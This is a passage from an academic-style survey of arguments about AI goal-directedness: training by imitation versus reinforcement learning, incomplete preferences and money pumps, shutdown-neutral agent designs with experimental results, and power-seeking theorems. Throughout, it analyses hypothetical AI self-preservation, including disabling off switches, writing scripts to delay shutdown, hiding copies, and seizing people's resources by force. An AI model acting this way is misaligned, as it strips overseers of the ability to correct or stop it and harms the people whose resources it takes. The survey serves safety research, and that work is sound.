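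He illustrates the gap with a classroom of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They don't care how much fake money they end up with, and trade only to make prices match numbers they find funny. The market is full of easy profits that nobody takes. One reply was that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to anyone who traded sensibly. This is right if at least one player wants the money and the others can't get more. But if all the players trade only to make funny numbers, nobody will exploit them.

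Training is more like the market with a serious player in it, because it keeps favouring whatever scores well. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore convincing for wasteful behaviour that lowers a system's score in training. But a system could score well because it pursues the outcome that training rewards, because it pursues something else that usually accompanies that outcome, or because it has learned habits that work in such tasks. These three kinds of system would look alike in training but might behave very differently with new powers or in an unfamiliar situation.

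### Whether training produces agents that care about outcomes

Developers train large language models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and so learns to imitate them. Later training includes reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high score.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their view of what this produces in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In November 2025, the founders of the AI company Mechanize attacked it: Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, took a position between them in January 2026. He is the head of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Byrnes gave his own account the next month, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). They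 expect different things from the two kinds of training:

| | Imitating people | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Friendly talk that is little evidence of what the system wants | More drive as the tasks get harder, towards ends nobody chose |
| Barnett and colleagues | Human-like behaviour, including human faults | Motives close to what developers train for, with faults they can correct |
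| Amodei | A wide range of human-like personalities | Mostly a selection among those personalities, which sometimes goes badly wrong |
| Byrnes | No ruthlessness by default | Ruthless pursuit of outcomes by default |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that abilities and wants develop together. According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI wants something, even without feelings, if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. They expect companies to keep asking AIs to solve harder problems. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the same supplement, gives the example of curing ageing, which they think would take a dogged and strategic AI that could reach a very deep understanding of biochemistry.

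In the earlier *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares argues that an AI needs some wants to pursue a target over a long period, but that it needn't want the target itself, even if training rewards it. One objection in the discussion was that a person can work out how to destroy the world without wanting to do it. The reply was that the person would still want something, such as to answer the question. This supports the claim that long-term work requires wants, but those wants could be modest. An AI that most wanted to answer the question well might have little reason to seize power.

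A system can also be extremely competent within narrow limits. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* gives the example of chess programs, which play far better than any person although they consider only legal moves. Such a program can still affect things outside the game. Suppose it searches so many positions that the computer runs out of memory, and the operating system closes other programs to free some. If the extra memory helps it win, training could reinforce this behaviour, even though the program has no model of other programs. A cap on memory would prevent this, but only if a developer foresaw the problem.

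Barnett and colleagues reject the claim that training produces desires that nobody chose, concluding that "you do get what you train for." Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which produced peacocks with enormous tails and people who like ice cream, neither of which would have been easy to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can alter an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which don't record what it learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly, so they think it is more like human learning, in which a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

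The comparison with learning is a good reason to expect motives to follow training more closely than evolution suggests, but it is weaker evidence that AIs won't care about outcomes. If training produces what it rewards, then rewarding systems for achieving outcomes by any method that passes a test may produce systems that pursue outcomes that way. Barnett and colleagues themselves count reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing the task properly, among the most plausible risks. Even an AI with human-like motives could be dangerous if it became far more powerful than everyone else, as a person could.

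They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no predictions testable on present systems. If friendly behaviour is never evidence of friendly motives, they argue, people would have to suspect that a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits is planning to poison the office. This is a fair criticism of any theory that treats all good behaviour as role-play. But the case for caution is stronger when training has directly rewarded friendly talk, since a system with other motives would have learned to talk the same way.

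Byrnes argues that an AI can do impressive things in only two practical ways. It can imitate skilled people, in which case it will usually be no more ruthless than they are, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. He expects that search to turn innocuous goals into ruthless ones. For example, a rule that it is bad to lie would become a rule that it is bad to be caught lying.

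In February 2026, Byrnes thought that language models owed almost all their abilities to imitation, and that this was why they weren't ruthless. He had already warned in *Foom & Doom 2*, the year before, that many of the reasons to feel good about current models were becoming less applicable. He doesn't expect imitation to lead to superintelligence. Suppose somebody seals millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans developed language, science and industry over such a period without outside help. Byrnes thinks the models could match this only if some process kept the new ideas that worked and discarded the rest. After centuries of this, he argues, little influence from the original human data would remain.

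A commenter replied that people invent things too, and that their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might invent things in the same way, or reinforcement learning might build on human-like goals without replacing them. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to apply it to an entirely new subject.

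Byrnes now appears to have underestimated either imitation or reinforcement learning. Amodei reported in January 2026 that models were making progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and they have gone much further since. If imitation made this possible, it can take a system further than Byrnes expected without making it ruthless. If reinforcement learning did, his own theory implies that people should expect more ruthless systems.

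Amodei disputes that AIs must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He describes the standard argument as a claim about generalisation, in which a model trained on many tasks finds that power helps with all of them and so learns to seek it everywhere. He calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives", and says predictions about how models will generalise have often been wrong. He thinks later training mostly selects from the personalities a model acquired in pre-training, and can also teach the model how to do a task, so that it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

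But Amodei takes a weaker version of the danger seriously. He argues that models develop many strange behaviours, and that some of these will be persistent and destructive. A model might learn from science fiction to rebel, or decide that it is in a video game where the aim is to defeat all the other players. It might enjoy power for its own sake, as some people do. In none of these cases does the model have to calculate that power would help with its task. Amodei also notes that models become more coherent as they learn to complete longer tasks, which would make any destructive behaviour harder to stop.

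One defence of his position contrasts two programming assistants. The first searches for the actions most likely to get the software written, and finds that taking over the world is one way to improve the odds. The second has learned to do the things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world, but has no inclination to act on it. Experts often work like the second assistant, acting on trained judgement without calculating the consequences of each step. But they also sent astronauts to the Moon, which took a lot of deliberate planning towards an outcome.

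Critics of Amodei reply that an assistant with this kind of drive would be more powerful than one without it, so somebody would eventually build one. This argument is about what people will choose to build, so it could be right even if training never accidentally made a programming assistant seek power.

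## Whether agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation

Shah accepts that people can describe any capable agent as a maximiser, and asks what they learn by doing so. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that even the description may be wrong. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that theorems prove that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and concluded that none proves this.

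The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, like similar results by Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, identifies which agents a utility function can describe. It doesn't show that other agents lose anything. Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it covers only agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley's main objection to Omohundro's proof is that it assumes an agent without circular preferences has ranked every pair of options, when the agent might have left some pairs unranked.

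The remaining arguments use money pumps. These arguments depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses, so they aren't theorems, and Thornley thinks the money pump for completeness depends on a doubtful assumption.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent that has to choose between two options may still have incomplete preferences, because it might choose arbitrarily without finding them equally good. Thornley's test for this is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer the first once it contains eleven. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. If so, they have a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

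No utility function can describe this person. If having no preference meant equal utility, the album would have the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar. But the egg with a dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone.

Economists doubted completeness long before this debate. In an abstract on PhilPeople, the researcher Sami Petersen recalls Robert Aumann's influential claim that the axiom neither describes people accurately nor sets a compelling standard for them.

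### The money pump and a rule that blocks it

Let A be the egg with a dollar, B the album, and A− the egg alone. The agent prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. It starts with A and knows which trades are coming.

1. A trader offers B for A. The agent has no preference between them, so it might accept.
2. The trader then offers A− for B. The agent has no preference here either, so it might accept again.

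The agent would then have the egg without the dollar, though it prefers what it started with. But unlike Yudkowsky's pizza diner, who preferred each new slice, this agent could refuse either trade without going against its preferences.

Thornley therefore suggests that the agent follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After turning down A, it refuses A− and keeps B. Refusing doesn't leave it worse off by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

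The rule would go against the agent's preferences only if it ruled out the better of two later options. Suppose the agent gives up A and must then choose between C and D, and it prefers C to D. The rule excludes C only if C is worse than A. In that case D is also worse than A, because D is worse than C. An agent that foresaw this would have kept A, so it never reaches a choice where the rule and its preferences conflict.

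This proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades it will face, and that it can predict its own later choices. If the agent lacks that knowledge, the rule can forbid every option it has left. For example, a fire might destroy the album after the agent has accepted it, leaving a choice between the egg alone and nothing. The rule forbids both because both are worse than A. Thornley replies that such a loss comes from ignorance and doesn't reveal a fault in the agent's preferences.

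*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) extends the idea to agents that face uncertainty. These agents compare whole plans, which specify what to do in every contingency. An agent may follow any plan that it now finds acceptable and that did not lose to a rival plan at an earlier choice. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss that it can foresee, and never passes up a sure gain. Instead of full transitivity, he needs only the weaker condition that the agent's preferences never go in a circle that includes a strict preference. If the agent predicts its own later choices, the result holds even when the chance of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it.

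In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley similarly argues that a person can have incomplete preferences and still make a series of choices rationally. He starts from a puzzle about someone who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari.

### Whether the past should matter

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality. He offers money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has, not on those it has already lost.

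Thornley's rule breaks this principle. Suppose two people own identical wedding albums. One inherited the album, while the other gave up the egg and a dollar for it. If somebody offers each of them the egg alone in exchange for the album, the rule allows the first person to accept but requires the second to refuse, though both have the same preferences and face the same choice. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to treat an outcome differently because of what one could have had instead.

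He also gives a version of the money pump meant to force the loss. It relies on a principle of caution, under which an agent should avoid a later choice that could leave it worse off but not better off. The obvious reply is that the agent can go on to that choice and decline the bad trade.

Giving different answers to identical offers is odd, but the rule only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open. Gustafsson is also asking what is rational, while the argument about AI depends on predicting how agents will behave. Training that penalised an agent for losing the dollar might remove the gap in its preferences, or it might teach the agent to refuse the second trade. The money pump gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

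Gustafsson's money pumps for the three axioms other than completeness assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the argument for completeness fails, those money pumps can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences must satisfy the other axioms.

Gaps in an agent's preferences do have a drawback, as *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) shows. Suppose an agent scores holidays for adventure and for comfort, and prefers one option to another only if it has a higher average score on both. A trek scores 10 for adventure and 0 for comfort, a spa scores 0 and 10, and a week at the coast scores 6 and 6. A coin toss between the trek and the spa averages 5 on each scale, so the agent prefers the coast to the toss. Yet it doesn't prefer the coast to either the trek or the spa, the only possible outcomes of the toss.

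Lederman proves that an agent with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options can't avoid such cases without giving up some other plausible axiom, such as independence. This makes incomplete preferences less attractive as a theory of rational choice, but it doesn't show that anyone could exploit the agent.

### Whether agents would close their own gaps

Even if an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses, it might do better with complete ones. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent has a reason to complete its preferences. Wentworth held the opposite view until Soares changed his mind.

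They picture an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and a veto. In their example, the two of them share a pizza and give the toppings these utilities:

| | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

From time to time, someone offers to replace Wentworth and Lorell's pizza with one that has a randomly chosen topping. Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could gain from a deal in which Wentworth sometimes allows the first swap and Lorell sometimes allows the second.

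They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose the deal moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy, and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. Overall, pepperoni replaces mushroom 10% of the time, which raises each person's expected utility by 0.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind will tend to commit themselves to more complete preferences until a utility function can describe them.

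They admit several weaknesses, including that the committee's members look ahead when they make the deal but not when they vote on trades. The two members might also disagree about which offers are coming, in which case no single deal may suit them.

Thornley replies that the problem comes from the veto rather than from the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent following his rule could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, because it has no preference against either trade. He is right about this example, and Petersen's proof supports him more generally by showing that an agent that follows Petersen's rule never passes up a foreseeable sure gain.

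Following such a rule can still make an agent behave as if it had fewer gaps. After giving up A for B, the agent in the money pump always refuses A−, just as it would if it preferred B to A−. This effect is called trammelling, and Petersen proves that it has limits when an agent meets options it had not foreseen. Suppose a mule can't compare any kind of hay with any kind of water. If it turns down good hay for water, it may have to refuse poor hay later. But its choice between the best hay and the best water stays arbitrary, however many offers it gets. The proof assumes that comparisons are transitive and leaves out chance events.

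Petersen argues that there is no trammelling if the mule knows all its options from the start. The mule picks hay or water arbitrarily and walks towards it. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred one to the other.

Wentworth objects that safety depends on what the agent does after it has picked a plan. Suppose an AI has no preference between a plan in which people press its off switch and one in which they don't. It might pick the second arbitrarily and then stop anyone from pressing the switch, as a maximiser would. This is a serious problem for any design that relies only on gaps in the agent's preferences. A safe design also has to limit what the agent will do to carry out the plan it picks.

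### What the objection does to the case for danger

Adam Bales accepts that there are exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but he rejects the overall argument, partly because there is no exploitation argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, a penny to avoid a 1% chance, and so on for ever smaller chances. This looks strange, but each penny removes some risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss.

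Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid every possible exploitation. A money pump does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Real exploiters more often use force, fraud or better information, and coherent preferences don't protect against those. Becoming coherent also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as learning how the stock market works.

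Even an AI that designs its own successor might not want the successor to be coherent. Suppose the pizza diner builds a robot to order for them. If the diner removes the circle from the robot's preferences by making it prefer onion to mushroom, the robot will pay to replace mushroom with onion, even though the diner prefers mushroom.

Bales ends with the claim that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving like maximisers, especially where exploitation is likely. This claim is weaker than the original argument but more plausible.

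An agent with incomplete preferences can still be dangerous, depending on which options it can't compare. One that can't compare paperclips with staples still prefers a factory that makes more of both, so it has a reason to acquire metal and energy. It also has a reason to disable its off switch if being switched off would mean fewer of each. And if it can't compare one more paperclip with the welfare of a town, it has no preference for sparing the town and might arbitrarily choose to destroy it. Thornley's objection removes one reason to expect a maximiser, but it doesn't refute the simpler argument about survival and resources.

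### Designing a gap about shutdown

Some researchers have tried to use incomplete preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on Thornley, Bales and Petersen to argue that designers can build AI tools whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't fit any overall utility function. Thornley proposes AI systems that don't care when people switch them off.

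He has proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will try to prevent its shutdown, while one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. An agent with complete preferences avoids both only if it is exactly indifferent. In the earlier off-switch example, the agent was indifferent when its replacement had an 85% chance of success. If that chance fell to 84%, the agent would disable the switch. An agent with a preferential gap would still have no preference after such a small change.

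In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. The agent would prefer good work to bad work in an hour-long run, but would have no preference between any hour-long run and any two-hour run. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, this makes the agent neutral, meaning it never gives anything up to change the chances of being shut down at different times. This is his answer to the problem Wentworth raised, because an agent that won't give anything up to stay on can't resist shutdown much.

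A case that researchers used to test language models shows how neutrality differs from maximisation. An AI is summarising a legal case, and its score depends on when it is shut down. It can spend some of its time on a script that makes a later shutdown more likely:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
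| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

A maximiser writes the script because 5.5 is more than 5.1, but a neutral agent doesn't, because the script lowers its score by two points whenever the shutdown comes.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train such agents with a reward that shrinks each time an agent repeats a run length in the same situation. The agent gets the most reward by varying the run length and doing the best work it can within each run. They first tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay their own shutdown.

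Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural networks. They measure how evenly an agent chooses among run lengths by the formula

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of each length. With two lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47 and an even split scores 1. On grids they had not seen before, conventionally trained agents scored 0, while agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75. The new agents also collected more of the coins available in runs of the length they chose, by 11% or 17% depending on the training method.

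In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported nearly perfect neutrality in a language model. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused their language-model results, so they repeated the experiments with larger models and shuffled options. In the October update, Cullen and colleagues report scores between 0.65 and 0.88 for four models, compared with 0.06 or less for the same models trained on a conventional reward. They also gave the models 500 problems like the one about the legal summary, and 300 more in which influencing the shutdown brought only a small gain. The models chose to pay for that influence in these shares of their answers:

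| Model | Main test, conventional reward | Main test, new reward | Small gain, conventional reward | Small gain, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The new training clearly has an effect, and it doesn't just make the models choose at random. When influencing the shutdown raised the score for at least one of the two shutdown times and lowered it for neither, the models influenced it at least 95% of the time. When doing so lowered both the score at each shutdown time and the expected score, they did it at most 8% of the time. But a neutral agent would never give up score to influence the shutdown, and on the main test all four models still did so about two-thirds of the time or more. They were also answering written questions, with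 no real shutdown at stake.

Neutrality wouldn't stop an agent from creating other programs to carry on its work if that improved its results no matter when it was shut down. Thornley's side replies that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide them in order to avoid shutdown. It might still hide them because people who found them could obstruct its work without shutting it down.

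*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether Thornley's design is necessary. Thornley's proof that agents will try to influence their shutdown assumes that they don't mind tampering with the button in itself. An agent that cares about people's wishes might strongly object to tampering once somebody has asked it to stop. It could also, as in Russell's proposal, take the request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found in the street but drops it when told to. His argument is a good reason not to expect every capable agent to resist shutdown. However, Thornley intends his design for agents whose goals have turned out badly, and such agents may not care what people ask.

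Thorstad also argues that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, while a maximiser gets 100. The first agent would still get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it collects every coin available in whichever run it chooses. Thornley argues that the loss will be smaller in real use, because agents usually can't choose exactly how long they will run, and a neutral agent works normally as long as it doesn't have to give anything up to get more time. Nobody has yet tested this. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral robot might not stop work to recharge.

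## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The off-switch calculation shows that an agent with one task has a reason to resist shutdown, but it doesn't show how many goals would give an agent the same reason. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to count them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They argued that the structure of an agent's environment can produce a tendency to seek power, even if the agent has no instinct for it. This was a reply to researchers who had dismissed the fear of power-seeking machines as anthropomorphism.

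### Counting goals

The theorems model the world as a finite list of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A reward function assigns every state a number, which the agent receives as a reward whenever it is in that state. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the agent's patience, because a reward's value is multiplied by γ for each step the agent has to wait. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it is one step away and about 3.5 if it is ten steps away. The agent always knows which state it is in and acts to get the largest possible discounted total.

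Suppose a very patient agent can move to an "off" state or to any of three others, and then stays there permanently. It will choose the state with the highest reward. If a computer draws all four rewards at random from the same range, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so off is best in one case in four. With 99 alternatives, it would be best in one case in a hundred. The agent usually avoids the off state because there are more alternatives, so it doesn't need to dislike being off.

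The agent's patience matters if the alternatives are more than one step away. Suppose the three other states lie behind a doorway. A completely impatient agent looks only one step ahead, so it compares the off state with the doorway, and each is better half the time.

Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" without random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Off gets the 10 in six of these, and another state gets it in the other 18. In their sense, most reward functions favour one option over another if, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many assignments favour the first option as the second. "Most" can therefore mean as little as half, leaving out ties.

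### Power and the two rooms

Turner and colleagues measure power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

- V(s) is the largest discounted total that the agent can earn starting from s.
- R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't change that.
- The average runs over many possible reward functions, so a state has more power if it suits more goals.
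- The fraction turns a total into an amount per step. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), and the fraction scales this back to 1.

If each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the off state has a power of 1/2, because it still collects that state's reward. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of the two states' rewards. With three states, its power is 3/4.

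The paper's main example has two rooms. From the start, the agent can switch itself off, go left or go right, and it can never come back. In the left room it can stay in one state, or alternate between that state and a second one where it can't stay. In the right room it can stay in either of two states. The table shows the results for an agent with almost perfect patience and rewards between 0 and 1:

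| First move | Power after the move | How often the move is best |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 24% |
| Left | 0.58 | 29% |
| Right | 0.67 | 47% |

Two theorems explain the pattern, and both hold for any discount rate. They compare the futures open to the agent, meaning the sequences of states it could bring about.

- **More options mean more power.** Suppose the futures open from one state include a copy of all those open from another, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states. Then the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions.
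- **Keeping options open tends to be best.** Suppose the futures that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, and the agent can reach these parts of the world only through those two actions. Then the first action is the better choice for most reward functions.

For any reward function that makes left better than right, the proof swaps the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right. Everything that made the left room attractive is now available in the right room, so right is better. Each reward function that favours left can be paired in this way with a different one that favours right, so at least as many favour right as favour left. However, the theorems compare options only in pairs. More reward functions favour right over left than the reverse, and the same is true of right over off, but right is the best of the three for fewer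 than half of them.

Few real environments contain such exact copies. The paper's most widely applicable theorem needs less symmetry, but it covers only agents that care solely about their average reward in the long run. Such agents tend to end up in whichever part of the world has more places to settle. An agent that has shut down can't reach anywhere else, so under most reward functions, avoiding shutdown is better. In Pac-Man, for example, turning towards a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

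The theorems prove something real about goals, but only about where an agent settles, not what it does on the way. Gaining power can also take longer than it is worth. In one of the paper's examples, a longer route leads to any of three final states and a shorter one leads to only two of them. The longer route gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is better only a third of the time, when the extra state is the best one. Keeping options open can also be harmless, since it gives a robot a reason not to break a vase. The theorems apply to rewards that depend on states, so they don't cover utility functions over whole histories, like the one that fits Shah's twitching robot.

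### Taking resources from a region

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already modelled resources directly, without counting goals. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each time step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may consume or produce resources. Its total utility is the sum of its utilities for the separate regions. According to Thorstad's (2024) summary in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to do so if the resources would yield more utility elsewhere.

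Suppose the people in one region own 10 units of metal, and the agent cares only about its factories in another. It can trade goods worth 2 units for 8 units of metal, or seize all 10 by using up resources worth 5. It gains 6 units by trading and 5 by force, so it trades. If better weapons reduce the resources needed for force to 3, it gains 7 by seizing the metal and stops trading. According to the Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI blog*, the model predicts cooperation only as long as the agent gains more from it than from taking the resources by force or other means.

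This result is closer to the feared outcome than a theorem about shutdown, because it concerns an agent taking things from people. But it assumes that the agent gives no weight to the region where people live, which step 4 of the argument has to establish.

### Agents that are not perfect

Real systems rarely find the best possible policy, so theorems about perfect agents might not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces perfection with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its utility function, can switch it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose Pac-Man can die at once, or escape and finish with either a cherry or an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six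 possible orders, and a fruit is best in the other four.

Their theorem generalises this count. Suppose every setting that leads to outcome A has n rearrangements that lead to outcome B, and no rearrangement is counted twice. Then the settings that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A by at least n to one. For Pac-Man, n is 2. The theorem covers many decision rules besides maximisation, including learning by trial and error which action gives the highest reward. It doesn't cover a rule that always runs into the ghost, because no setting changes what that rule does. Like the off-switch calculation, the theorem doesn't depend on steps 1 to 3.

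Turner and Tadepalli also look at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other treasure. A learning program called DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no change to its rewards can make it leave. A program that explores better can find a sword in a later room. If it stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping their values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, so that agents will start to seek power only once they are capable enough.

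Training also rules out many goals that these theorems count. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the goals that fit what the agent did in training. Such goals can still call for different actions in unfamiliar situations. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

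Krakovna and Kramar place a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Each swap of rewards between states it never met in training produces another goal that fits its behaviour in training. If the agent could keep returning to n states, at least n/(n + 1) of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, that is three-quarters, as in the example with four states. A state counts towards n only if the agent is patient enough for repeated visits to be worth more than its single visit to the off state. At γ = 0.9, a state where it could stay counts if it is at most 22 steps away.

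This brings the theorems closer to real training, but it requires strong assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, no state can have a negative reward, and nothing the agent met in training can be reachable from the new situation. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks at random among the goals that fit. That assumption is the hardest to accept, because trained systems often carry familiar patterns over to new cases. For example, an agent that has accepted shutdown in many situations may well accept it in a new one.

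### Turner's later doubts

Turner has since sharply criticised this use of the theorems. In a post introducing *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner called the study of optimal policies "a red herring for alignment" but still thought that the newer paper might apply to realistic agents. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner lists both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets the thousands of hours spent on such theorems.

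Turner argues that counting the possible results of training is a bad way to predict the actual result. The same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, yet they often do well on new ones. He also argues that a trained system does not necessarily pursue reward. In the usual training methods, reward is a number that controls how strongly training reinforces whatever the system has just done, so a theorem about maximising reward may not describe anything inside the system.

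Turner's criticism doesn't extend to systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time to achieve outcomes in a wide variety of settings, Turner agreed that this might be dangerous, because an AI trained for agency may well acquire it and may pursue its aims across many situations. Turner still didn't think it obvious that this would lead to disaster by default. Developers have since made much more use of training that rewards outcomes, so this exception now covers much of what they do.

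### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Even if the theorems apply to trained agents, they may not show that those agents are dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to rule anybody. Power in Turner and colleagues' formula is only the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wants to save whales seeks power whenever it gets into a better position to save them. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents pursuing power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad accepts that resistance to shutdown would matter if an AI were already attempting this, because people couldn't easily stop it. But he finds little in the theorems to show that an AI would try. Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it with fewer others to deal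 with.

The best reply combines the theorems with the rest of the argument. If people can switch an agent off, an agent that wants to keep running has a reason to take that ability away from them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give it a reason to take people's resources as well. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that results about convergence are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This reply works if the agent cares little about people and is strong enough to overpower them, but Thorstad is right that the shutdown theorems don't establish either condition.

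He next replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave the network. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and there are three ordinary states outside it. If the rewards for all 100 states are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best state is in Dreamland 97% of the time. By the reasoning that led most agents to avoid shutdown, most agents should now enter Dreamland and stay there. Developers could then remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland.

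A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise that the dream states are all much alike and treat the whole network as it treats being off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting argument, because if 97 states can amount to one, we can no longer infer what an agent will do from the number of states.

The analysis of Montezuma's Revenge suggests a better version of the reply. In part of that analysis, reward depends only on which items the agent holds, so two screens are worth the same if the agent holds the same items in both. If agents value features of the world in this way, Dreamland offers very little variety, while the world outside offers many combinations of things to value. The tendency to avoid shutdown then returns, but it depends on which features agents care about, and that can't be settled by a theorem. Dreamland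 also wouldn't work as a safety measure, since an agent that wants paperclips has no reason to go there, however many states it contains.

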